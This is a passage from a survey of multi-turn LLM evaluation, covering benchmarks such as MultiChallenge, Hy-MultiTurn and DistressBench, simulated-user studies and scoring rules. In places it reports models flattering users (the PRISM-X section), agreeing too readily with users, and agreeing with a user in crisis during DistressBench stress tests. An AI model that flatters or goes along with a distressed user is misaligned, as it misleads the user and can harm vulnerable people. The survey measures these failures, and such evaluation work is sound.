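| Self-coherence | Stand by earlier statements when the user contradicts them | 50 | 45.5 | 34.1 |

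The overall score is the unweighted average of the four category scores, which is 41.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37.2 for o1-preview. Because the editing category has fewer items than the memory category, one editing item counts nearly three times as much as one memory item.

These scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the items. A language model playing the user tried to get another model to make a mistake, and human editors revised the conversation. The researchers kept it only if at least three of six leading models failed, so the average score of those six could not exceed 50%. The scores are useful for comparing models, although they may be unfair to the six. They don't measure how often people run into these failures.

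The best scores have since doubled. By October 2026, Scale Labs, which publishes Scale AI's benchmarks, listed GPT 6.1 Sol at 81.95, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70 and Muse Spark at 75.52, with overlapping error margins of four to five points. Part of the rise could come from changes to the test. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) describe a new judge and revisions to 54 items, though they say the difficulty stayed the same. In their March results, the best model passed 82% of the memory items, but no model passed more than 57.5% of the editing items.

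### Thirty turns of basketball

MultiChallenge's conversations are short, and its scores did not clearly rise or fall with the number of turns. *MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses written commentary on 120 basketball and ice hockey games to make conversations averaging 33 turns. The user passes on the commentary in instalments and asks about the score, earlier events or a player's effect on the game, sometimes with an unrelated maths problem in between. The model answers every message, and DeepSeek-V3 grades its answers against a checklist. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 23 models, with 72.4 out of 100.

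A separate experiment kept the commentary the same and changed only the number of messages. With all the commentary in one message, o1 scored 81.4 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79.8. Over 20 turns, o1 fell to 63.3 while Claude rose slightly to 81.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 92 both ways. A test with one long message would have ranked o1 just ahead of Claude and would not have shown that o1 falls 18 points behind over 20 turns.

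More turns can also improve accuracy. In another experiment, models had to report the current score either once, after a whole quarter, or after each of 20 instalments. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 10% with one instalment to 91% with 20, presumably because it only had to update its last answer. Relying on earlier answers hurt o3-mini, whose early errors affected its later answers.

### Six ways to lose track

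Hy-MultiTurn, which Ye and colleagues at Tencent and Peking University released in July 2026, has 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. The researchers read failed conversations from a large Chinese chatbot and identified six recurring problems. They then wrote new conversations to test each problem separately. The table gives one example of each problem, with the best and worst scores among 22 model configurations.

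| What it tests | Example | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a constraint | The user mentions cat hair on the couch in turn 2. In turn 45, they ask for ten flowers, such as lilies, which are deadly to cats. | 71.2 | 19.2 |
| Carrying out many precise instructions | A recipe must gain sesame oil but keep ten ingredients, so another ingredient has to go and the nutrition figures change. | 87.4 | 58.4 |
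| Tracking changing constraints | A monthly price goes from 99 to 79, then 129, then back to 99. The user asks for the final price list. | 90.0 | 19.6 |
| Finding the right objects | From ten potted plants, the model must select those that fit a complicated description of type, place and symptoms. | 95.2 | 44.4 |
| Holding back from action | A drug batch may go into quarantine only after a formal trigger. None has occurred, but a manager wants a list of quarantine actions. | 64.8 | 49.8 |
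| Working out what "it" means | The user asks whether "it" still goes that way, meaning a type of refund request from a dozen turns earlier. | 78.0 | 20.8 |

In the pricing example, the annual price depends on the monthly one. If the final discount factor is 0.85, the annual price is 99 × 12 × 0.85, or 1,009.80. A model that still uses the old monthly price of 129 would give 1,315.80, which is wrong but looks plausible.

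Longer conversations were not necessarily harder. Those about holding back have only 12 to 15 turns, yet their top score was the lowest of any type. The best model scored 90 on the conversations with changing constraints, which have 25 to 76 turns.

Each task has a list of weighted requirements. The main score is the share of the total weight that the reply satisfies, while the strict score is the share of replies that satisfy every requirement. In three of the six kinds of test, a serious error sets both scores to zero. For example, a reply that recommends lilies to the cat owner scores zero, however well it describes the other nine flowers. GPT-5.5 led with a main score of 77.2% but a strict score of only 41.1%, so well over half of its replies needed correcting. Grok 4.5 was close behind with 75.8% and 39.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stronger models have come out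 since.

A program checks the recipes and other precise instructions. For the other five kinds, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each judge whether a reply meets each requirement. Pairs of judges agreed on 94.1% of decisions. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.835, implying that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement. Qwen was the most lenient, and Claude Opus 4.6's score varied by 8.7 points depending on the judge. But the judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.98, and did not clearly favor models from their own company.

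This is much more reassuring than MultiChallenge's 37%, probably in large part because the requirements are narrow. But it doesn't prove that the judges are right, since three language models could make the same mistake.

### Why one score is not enough

The overall score weights the six kinds of test almost equally, but they rank the models differently. The ranking for tracking changing constraints correlates at only 0.47 to 0.64 with the rankings for remembering constraints, following precise instructions, holding back and working out references.

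A high average score can hide a weakness in one skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fifth overall and second on both remembering constraints and working out references, but 19th of 22 on tracking changes. In one pricing task, it reported a price that the user had since replaced.

The models' ranking can therefore depend on how the score is weighted. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Tencent's Hy3 overall by 71.7 to 67.2, but Hy3 would lead by 72.1 to 64.6 if tracking changes counted for half of the score and the other five kinds shared the rest. That weighting may be more realistic for someone who spends most conversations revising plans.

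Equal weights don't give each ability equal influence on the ranking either. Scores for tracking changes span 70 points, while those for holding back span only 15, so tracking changes can move a model much further up or down. A single-turn benchmark could predict the overall ranking quite well and still miss a weakness like Gemini's. The separate scores are more useful, though each is based on only about 35 tasks.

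Even six scores don't cover everything that goes wrong in long conversations. Ye and colleagues used a language model to label 1,875 conversations that were likely to contain problems, each at least four turns long. The model labelled 1,354 of them as having a serious problem, and 47.5% of these fitted one of the six kinds of problem. Most of the rest were failures such as invented facts, cut-off replies and gaps in specialist knowledge, which single-turn tests can also reveal.

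### What freezing a conversation makes possible

A developer can run a fixed conversation on a new model a year later and know that any change in the replies didn't come from a different user. Competing models also get the same requests, unlike in an open arena.

Prepared conversations also help identify the cause of a failure. When Kwan and colleagues inserted six unrelated turns between a document and the questions about it, Vicuna 13B's score fell from 6.6 to 5.6. When they put the unrelated turns before the document, it fell only to 5.9. Both conversations were equally long, so the distance between the document and the questions caused much of the loss. GPT-4's score hardly changed in either case. Ye and colleagues fix the correct answer and the grading before they add irrelevant turns, then check that none of these turns changes the answer.

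### What the frozen replies hide

In a prepared conversation, the model's replies can't change what the user says next. If the model asks a useful question, the next message won't answer it unless the author anticipated the question. In the quarantine example, the user asks in turn two for a table of all batches but hasn't named any yet. A model might reasonably ask which batches there are, but in turn three the user still says to keep "this complete disposition table" on file. The model then has to continue a conversation that no longer makes sense.

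Supplying the assistant's replies prevents such breaks but also keeps the tested model's own mistakes out of the conversation. In MultiChallenge's self-coherence items, for instance, another model usually wrote the statements that the tested model must stand by. These items test whether the tested model agrees too readily with the user, but not whether it contradicts its own earlier replies.

Hy-MultiTurn gives every model the same earlier replies in only two of its six kinds of test, finding objects and working out references. To measure how much supplied history matters, Ye and colleagues ran 17 model configurations on three of the other kinds with each model's own replies, with fixed replies from GPT-5.5, and with the assistant's replies removed.

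| Average score | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a constraint | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Tracking changing constraints | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Holding back from action | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Removing the models' earlier replies helped them track changes as much as replacing those replies with good ones. The models' own summaries had probably preserved outdated values that conflicted with the user's corrections. Models remembered constraints better only when given GPT-5.5's replies. A strong model may turn a passing remark about cat hair into an explicit reminder to choose pet-safe plants, which the tested model can then follow. Supplied history can make a test easier by removing mistakes or adding reminders.

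The models' ranking changed less than their scores. The Spearman correlation between the ranking with the models' own replies and the ranking with GPT-5.5's replies, calculated from the paper's scores, is 0.91 for tracking changes and 0.79 for remembering constraints. On remembering constraints, DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked last with its own replies, scoring 13.8, and sixth with GPT-5.5's, scoring 54.3. Some of the movement is chance, because each model had only one run per condition. But a developer who tested this model only with GPT-5.5's replies could easily miss how badly it does with its own.

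### Correct replies and preferred replies

Multi-IF, MultiChallenge, MARS-Bench and Hy-MultiTurn grade whether a reply is correct or follows the user's requirements, not which of two replies people would choose. MT-Eval and MT-Bench-101 come closer to measuring preference because they grade replies from 1 to 10, but their judges still apply criteria specific to each task. If one of these benchmarks ranks models differently from a single-turn preference test, the cause may be the grading criteria rather than the number of turns.

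Rankings can disagree even when both tests are multi-turn, as they do for GPT-5. In LMArena's multi-turn ranking of October 2025, the reasoning version of GPT-5 was behind Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard, it scored 63.2, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 57.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 53.6. GPT-5 may be better at keeping track of a conversation while writing replies that people like less, but the two tests also use different conversations, so this comparison can't prove it.

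Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations using existing replies. They could take MultiChallenge items that one model passed and another failed, show people the full conversation with both replies, and ask which reply they prefer. Showing other people only the last message and the two replies would reveal how much the history affects people's choices. If many people still chose the reply suggesting almond cake after reading about the allergy, preference votes would miss the failure no matter how many turns the conversation had.

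## Testing with simulated users

Researchers can use a second language model to simulate the user, as Laban and colleagues did with their split instructions. The user's messages can then depend on the tested model's replies without researchers having to recruit people.

### How the loop works

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, describe the general procedure:

1. The simulated user receives a goal, some background and often a profile of how the person writes. For example, it may have to plan three dinners for a family with a nut allergy, in short messages.
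2. It writes a message.
3. The tested model, which sees only the conversation, replies.
4. The simulated user reads the reply and either writes another message or ends the conversation.
5. A judge or a program grades the finished conversation, or what came out of it, such as a document.

The simulated user and the tested model need different information. If the tested model had the whole profile from the start, it could plan the dinners in one reply, and there would be no conversation to test.

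A simulated user can answer the model's questions, so the model benefits more from asking a good one than it would in a frozen conversation. The simulated user can also complain about a mistake, such as almonds on the shopping list.

The disadvantage is that the score also depends on the model that plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the same customer-service agent, GPT-4o, on the same 115 retail tasks with different simulated customers. It completed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who saw only these two figures might think the agent had improved.

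### SimulatorArena and the value of a profile

Dou and colleagues tested whether simulated users lead to the same ratings as real ones. They first collected 909 conversations between people and nine chat models. In about half, the model tutored someone through a maths problem, and in the rest it helped them write an email, a blog post or a story. The tutoring conversations averaged 7.8 turns and the writing conversations 6.9, and both kinds took more than 20 minutes. Afterwards, each person rated the conversation from 1 to 10.

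GPT-4o then played the user on the same tasks. Given only the task and an instruction to think before writing, it wrote messages of about 90 words in the tutoring sessions, compared with 15 or 16 for people. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o extract a profile from each real conversation. The full profile covered what the person knew or wanted, along with more than 25 features of their style, such as how often they asked for clarification. The best tutoring simulator used only the features describing how people interact, and its messages averaged 23.5 words.

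GPT-4o also rated the simulated conversations. The table shows the Spearman correlations between its ratings and people's at three levels of averaging. The middle row uses one average per model for each difficulty level or document type.

| Ratings compared | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, best profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
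| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine models | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the middle row, where profiles clearly help, but someone choosing a model needs the last row. In that row, the tutoring simulators ranked the models nearly as people did, with or without a profile, while the document simulators ranked them poorly.

The human ratings explain much of this difference. For documents, seven of the nine models averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, so there was hardly any ranking to recover. The other two, both versions of Phi-3, averaged 7.45 and 5.92. Pearson's correlation, which accounts for the size of the gaps, was 0.93 for the same nine models and the same simulator. The simulated users could evidently identify a bad writing assistant but couldn't rank the good ones as people did.

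Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge rather than the simulated user. Across the 27 groups, GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. When simulated users replaced the people in the conversations, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70.

The match in outcomes was also mixed. Ratings of the finished documents correlated at 0.81. In tutoring, the agreement score (macro F1) for whether the simulated student got the right answer when the real one had was 0.67, where chance would give about 0.5.

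These results may somewhat overstate how well the simulator performs, because each profile came from the conversation the simulator then had to match. A developer testing a new model has no such conversation and must reuse profiles from other people's chats.

### Real customers in place of simulated ones

τ-bench is a test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays an airline passenger or a shopper. The agent has to follow company policy while it changes bookings or orders, and a program checks the resulting database. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in its 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

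They summarise how closely each simulator matches people in the User-Sim Index, the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare behaviour. For each habit, such as being polite, the score is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H the human rate. People used a polite expression in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. The other two scores start at 100 and lose points for the average difference from people in survey ratings and in the agent's success rate. For success, the researchers first group tasks by difficulty, so errors on easy and hard tasks can't cancel out.

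| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information each message gives | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Uncertainty and clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Survey ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| **Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all the simulators. The largest gap between simulators and people was in style. 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human customer gave just a name and postcode, hit an authentication error and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained everything politely and finished in three turns.

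Simulators also tended to suggest another approach when something went wrong, whereas people repeated themselves or complained. The evidence for this is rougher because the program counts certain words anywhere in the conversation, not only after the agent makes an error.

Most general-purpose simulators overstated how well the agent did with people. It succeeded in 63.6% of the human conversations and in up to 77.8% of the simulated ones. Four models trained to imitate people gave success rates below 63.6%, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

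A higher index doesn't always mean a more accurate success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9 on the index, yet the agent's success rates with it differed from those with human users by an average of 8.6 points, compared with 11.9 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Someone who only wants to estimate how often an agent succeeds should look at the success-rate part of the index separately.

After each conversation, people answered a survey about the agent, and GPT-5.1 answered the same survey. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale's range for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall quality. They were slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task.

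People also disagreed with the program that checks the database. They said that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful, and that a third of those it passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. More realistic simulated customers would not fix this, because the disagreement is about what counts as success.

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person can make its results less accurate. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its error in estimating the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 points.

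### Too little friction

Customer service is a narrow setting, and these participants were playing a role. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from 1,000 real conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, in which people spent at least four turns on one task. The tasks cover 16 subjects, from song lyrics to health. A language model summarised each person's goal, and seven simulators then pursued the same goals in conversations with GPT-4o-mini.

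The researchers compare the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions:

- *What users do:* the intent of each message and the feedback it gives the model.
- *What users reveal:* emotion, personal details and knowledge of the subject.
- *How users write:* length, language and errors.

One way to test simulated users is to compare the whole distribution of their conversations with that of real users, because a simulated conversation can look plausible on its own even if a thousand of them are far too similar. For feedback, the comparison uses the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of labels that would have to change for the two distributions to match. This distance was 45% for GPT-4o-mini with a generic profile and 27.5% for GPT-5.2, but only 6.7% for UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages from WildChat.

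The prompted simulators praised the assistant too often and volunteered too much about themselves. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, simulating a user, wrote 659 with a generic profile and 2,102 with one tailored to the task. An assistant given this much context rarely has to ask for missing information or guess, so Liu and colleagues warn that such tests may be too optimistic. They did not compare the assistant's performance with real and simulated users, so the direct evidence for inflated scores comes from studies like that of Zhou and colleagues. The real users were also talking to different assistants, which may explain some of the differences in user behaviour.

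*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares real users' next messages in WildChat with simulated ones. Real users' pushback depended on whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed their position. The main GPT simulator's pushback depended on this much less, and the simulator often just restated the request. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users, so not all language models share this weakness.

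Training on real messages can make simulated users more convincing, at least in a familiar setting. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on about 88,000 technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. Volunteers could hardly tell the best model's conversations from real ones, and rated GPT-4o-mini's the least realistic. But realism may not transfer to other tasks. UserLM, which came closest to real chatbot users in Liu and colleagues' comparison, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

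### AnthroBench

Simulated users can be useful without being realistic in every way. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents AnthroBench, which measures 14 behaviours that can make a chat model seem human, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have had a childhood. Gemini 1.5 Pro plays the user, who might want to plan a trip or talk about burnout. It opens each conversation with one of 960 prepared messages and continues for five turns. Three LLM judges then check every reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a program counts first-person pronouns.

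For nine of the 14 behaviours, the behaviour first appeared after turn one in at least half of the conversations that contained it. A single-turn test with the same openings would have missed those cases. Longer conversations may just give a behaviour more chances to appear, rather than bring it out. If a model had a constant 10% chance of showing it in every reply, about three quarters of first appearances within five turns would still come after the first turn. After one such behaviour, others were more likely in the next reply, which is stronger evidence that the conversation matters, although some topics may invite more of these behaviours throughout.

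Ibrahim and colleagues then checked the measurements with 1,101 people. They prompted one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to behave very much like a human and another to do so much less, and AnthroBench clearly distinguished the two. Each participant talked to one version for 10 to 20 minutes. Participants rated how human it seemed on a five-point scale, giving the more human-like version an average of 4 and the other 3.25. Those who had talked to the more human-like version also described it in more human terms.

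The simulated test therefore predicted which version people would find more human. But the researchers had deliberately made the two versions very different, whereas the four commercial models they tested had similar results, so the human study is no evidence that AnthroBench would rank those four as people would. Changing the simulated user changed how often individual behaviours occurred, but the four broad categories stayed in the same order of frequency.

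### The right score or the right order

Absolute scores from simulated users are often wrong, and the size and direction of the error vary. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 τ-bench tasks, three for each possible number of successes in five simulated runs, from zero to five. The agent succeeded with 39.0% of American participants on tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated runs, and with 30.8% on tasks it had never solved in simulation.

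Part of the second gap is a selection effect, since some tasks that failed all five runs would have succeeded at least once in the next five. Across all the levels, the average was 50% with simulated users, by design, and 45.2% with humans. The difference is small because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), so one simulated customer can't represent both groups well.

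Inflated scores can change a ranking if some models gain more than others. Suppose one model asks about allergies before planning dinner and another never does. Real users often forget to mention their allergies, so the first model has an advantage with them. If a simulated user explains everything in the opening message, that advantage disappears, and the second model may even win because it suggests a menu sooner.

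Neither τ-bench study can show how often rankings change, because each tested only one agent with people. The best direct test besides SimulatorArena is *PRISM-X*, by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026). In it, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models side by side and ranked them. The models were a standard Llama model, two versions trained on people's preferences and one with personal information in its prompt. GPT-4o then played each participant, using their survey answers, in separate conversations with the same four models.

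The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the people did, and the two sets of estimated strengths had a Pearson correlation of 0.98. A random ordering of four models would match exactly one time in 24, so this evidence is encouraging but limited. The agreement also depended on the researchers randomising the models' positions, because the simulated users ranked the model shown first as best in 44.9% of trials and the one shown last in only 7.2%.

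The simulation was hardly better than guessing at identifying an individual participant's favourite model. It was correct in 32.3% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

In *PRISM-X*, real users chose a favourite after a single turn, with one reply from each of four models, before continuing the conversations. These first choices put the models in the same order as the final rankings. However, the conversations were short, and people may have wanted to stay consistent with their first choice.

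Taken together, the human comparisons support using simulated users to separate clearly better models from clearly worse ones, but not to predict real users' success rates or to rank good models with similar scores.

Simulated users can also give a misleading picture of how a fault develops. In the human conversations in *PRISM-X*, a more flattering message from the user tended to precede a more flattering reply from the model, but in the simulated conversations it tended to precede a less flattering one. In both, more flattery from the model predicted more from the user. A developer using only simulated users to study whether users and models draw each other into flattery would therefore have seen the pattern in only one direction, from model to user.

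### What a conversation costs

In SimulatorArena, a tutoring conversation cost about $0.09 with the best simulator and $5.33 with a person. A document conversation cost $0.10 with a simulator and $6.50 with a person, so $1,000 would buy about 10,000 simulated document conversations or 150 human ones.

The cost difference is smaller when conversations are short. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour for an experiment that took 52 minutes and produced about 16 conversations per person, or about £0.65 per conversation before recruitment fees. Checking that a simulator works also costs money. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 collecting human conversations and about $50,000 on model use across all their experiments.

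Running more conversations reduces the random error in a score, but it can't correct for simulated users who are too cooperative. Testing with several simulators can reveal some of this problem. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained assistants with one simulator and tested them with others. The results with the unfamiliar simulators reproduced the gap the researchers had found with people.

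Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Developers should report whether the models' ranking stays the same. At SimulatorArena's prices, testing ten models on 50 tutoring conversations each would cost about $2,700 with people and $45 with simulators.

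## Scoring a whole conversation

Whether a person, a script or a language model plays the user, evaluators have to turn the conversation into a score. They can rate every reply, only the last one, or the conversation as a whole, or they can count user actions, such as correcting the model. The choice of method can change which of two models scores higher.

### Five turns and two winners

Suppose two models each help someone plan the nut-free dinners. Model A writes excellent replies but suggests an almond crumble in turn three. Its user spends turn four pointing this out, and A replaces the almonds with oats. Model B is plainer but remembers the allergy, so its user can spend turn four asking about drinks. In turn five, both users ask for a cooking timetable. A rater who has followed the conversations grades each reply from 1 to 10, with these invented results:

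| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Model B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The winner depends on the scoring rule:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five grades | 35/5 = 7.0 | 37/5 = 7.4 | B |
| Number of turns with the higher grade | 3 | 2 | A |
| Grade of the last reply | 9 | 8 | A |
| Lowest grade | 1 | 7 | B |
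| One grade for the whole conversation, from an alarmed parent | 4 | 8 | B |
| User corrections per turn | 1/5 = 20% | 0/5 = 0% | B |
| Share of corrections that the model acted on | 1/1 = 100% | 0/0, no score | A, by default |

If the score is the number of turns each model won, the almonds count as one lost turn, no worse than a slightly dull reply. If only the last reply is graded, the almonds don't affect the score, though this rule would have favoured B if they had come in turn five. A single grade for the conversation can reflect everything in it, but the rater has to decide how much one dangerous suggestion counts against four good replies.

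A rater who hadn't read about the allergy might give the crumble a 9, which would raise A's average to 8.6 and put it well ahead.

### Which differences human raters notice

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* compares five ways of collecting ratings from paid online workers:

1. The worker chats with one model and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting.
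2. At the end of the same chat, the worker rates the model from 1 to 5 on similar qualities.
3. The worker sees a reply from each of two models after every message and picks one, which becomes part of the conversation.
4. The worker reads two finished conversations, each between a person and a different model, and picks the better model.
5. The worker does the same with conversations in which each model talked to itself.

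The researchers tested these methods on BlenderBot 3B, a chat model from Facebook, and three variants they expected to be worse. The first was the same model without a minimum reply length. The second had 90 million parameters instead of 2.7 billion. The third was trained only on Reddit posts, without BlenderBot's further training on dialogue. The chats had six turns. The table shows how often each method favoured BlenderBot 3B on overall preference.

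| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the model without dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Two models, whole conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Two models, whole conversations with themselves | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| One model, every turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| One model, whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

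No method was best for all three comparisons. Raters noticed the difference in length mainly when they saw both models' text, especially two complete conversations side by side. Choosing between replies during a chat best distinguished the model without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. The researchers suspect that a person who has just written a message notices such a reply more easily than someone who reads the conversation later. The larger and smaller models differed only in small ways, and rating each model on its own showed these differences slightly better than comparing the two directly.

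The 93% is partly a result of how the researchers combined the turns. They left out the first turn and counted a conversation as a win for BlenderBot 3B if it won most of the other five. It won 82% of the individual choices in those turns. If the choices were independent, winning 82% of them would mean winning about 96% of conversations, so counting conversations makes the same preference look stronger. But even 82% is well above the 70% from people who read whole conversations.

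First-turn results were a poor predictor of later ones. Every chat opened with the user writing "Hi!", and BlenderBot 3B did very badly against the smaller model in that turn, probably because it said hello back less often. A single-turn test with that message would have ranked the smaller model higher. In all three comparisons, BlenderBot 3B tended to do better in later turns.

When raters pick a reply after every message, they also filter mistakes out of the conversation, as votes do on LMArena. If the rater rejects model A's almond crumble, the user never has to correct the model, so nobody finds out how well it recovers. When raters compare two complete conversations instead, each model's mistakes stay in.

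Whole-conversation ratings have a different weakness. When the researchers predicted workers' final ratings from the same workers' ratings of each turn, later turns generally had more influence. If a rater gave the five dinner turns weights of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5, model A's weighted average would be 7.8 and model B's 7.7, so A would win because its mistake came in the middle. HUMAINE could have the same weakness because participants answer its five questions after the conversation.

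Rating one model at a time took about 4.4 hours per model, while each pairwise comparison took about six hours per question. Single ratings therefore take less work when there are many models, but they varied so much from day to day that the researchers had to test all four models at the same time. A developer who compares a new model's ratings from March with ratings from January may mistake a change in the raters for a difference between the models.

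The study covers only three pairs of models, all weak by current standards. It also measures a method's success by how strongly it favours the model the researchers expected to win. In the length comparison especially, a method that brings out people's taste for longer replies may not be the best at identifying the more useful model.

### Agreement on the last reply and on every reply

Per-turn ratings help find where a conversation went wrong only if raters agree on which turns were bad. *DistressBench*, which tests how models respond to people in a mental-health crisis, had trouble getting raters to agree on this. Clinicians wrote the user's messages and revised a list of requirements for each conversation, about ten on average, such as directing the user to a suitable crisis service. Each model writes all its own replies, but LLM judges grade only the last one. The score is the share of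 requirements that reply meets, weighted by importance.

To check the judges, three clinicians independently decided whether final replies met 2,908 requirements. They also rated 492 individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and said whether each was fit to send. Agreement on the requirements was good, with a kappa of 0.64. For the individual replies, kappa was only about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send, and the researchers withdrew their turn-by-turn analysis.

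The formula for kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that Ye and colleagues also report, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On the final-reply requirements, two clinicians gave the same verdict 83.4% of the time. Given how often they answered yes and no overall, chance would have produced about 53.9% agreement, so kappa is (0.834 − 0.539) / (1 − 0.539), or 0.64.

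Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. The clinicians gave the same verdict on 92.8% of the requirements about disclaimers, such as saying the model is not a clinician, yet kappa was only 0.27. Models met these requirements so rarely that two raters who nearly always answered no would agree about 90% of the time by chance.

The kappa of 0.03 could have a similar explanation. If each clinician called 95% of replies safe, they could agree on about 91% of replies and still have a kappa that low. But they would hardly ever object to the same replies, and a turn-by-turn analysis depends on those shared objections.

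The result leaves open whether people can judge individual turns. The clinicians had specific requirements for the last reply but only general questions for the others, so the two sets of ratings differ in what was asked as well as in the reply's position. Even on the last reply, the clinicians agreed less when a requirement was open to interpretation. They gave the same verdict on 89.5% of requirements about crisis resources but only 75.1% of those about recognising the user's distress, because the instructions didn't specify whether a reply had to name the distress or could just act on it. A fairer test of per-turn rating would give the clinicians equally specific requirements for every turn.

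Labeling whole conversations avoids the need to agree on a turn but can't show when a failure occurred. In a separate part of *DistressBench*, testers tried to make one model fail in 20 conversations of about 40 turns each. They marked 18 as containing at least one serious violation, such as agreeing with the user in a crisis instead of helping, but it is unclear whether the violations came early or late.

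### Why a lower multi-turn average need not mean decline

Models average 0.685 on *DistressBench*'s multi-turn conversations and 0.742 on its single-turn ones, possibly because the multi-turn tasks are harder. The scoring rule may also contribute to the gap. A model that gives a crisis number in turn one and doesn't repeat it in turn three gets no credit for giving it, although the user already has the number.

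To measure how much the rule matters, the researchers also gave credit for requirements met in any turn. On 41 multi-turn conversations, this changed the LLM judges' verdicts on 202 of 1,500 requirements, 193 of them from failed to met. The share of requirements met rose by about 12 points, twice the difference between the multi-turn and single-turn averages. The comparison is rough because the 12-point figure weights all requirements equally, but it shows that the choice of rule alone could account for a difference as large as the one between the averages.

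The final-reply rule matched the clinicians' verdicts much better, with a kappa of 0.81 against 0.61. But the researchers had told the clinicians to grade the last reply, so, as they point out, the closer match doesn't make it the better rule. The right rule depends on the requirement. A crisis number given in turn one remains useful later in the conversation, whereas a harmful suggestion in turn one is still harmful even if the last reply is faultless.

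Testing for a decline over turns would take the control that Laban and colleagues used, with all of a user's messages combined into one.

### Can an LLM judge find the bad turn?

LLM judges could rate far more conversations than clinicians, if they can find the mistakes. MT-Bench's judge sometimes confused two models' replies after only two turns. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, tested newer judges on pairs of longer conversations with a planted flaw. They made each pair as follows:

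1. Choose a document, such as a machine-learning paper, a biomedical article or a company's annual report.
2. Choose one of seven flaws, for example contradicting an earlier statement or forgetting an earlier instruction.
3. Have GPT-5.5 write two separate conversations about the document. Both contain a situation in which the flaw could arise, but the model makes the mistake in only one of them, in a single turn.
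4. Have GPT-5.5 check that the flaw is in the right turn and that the document supports everything else.

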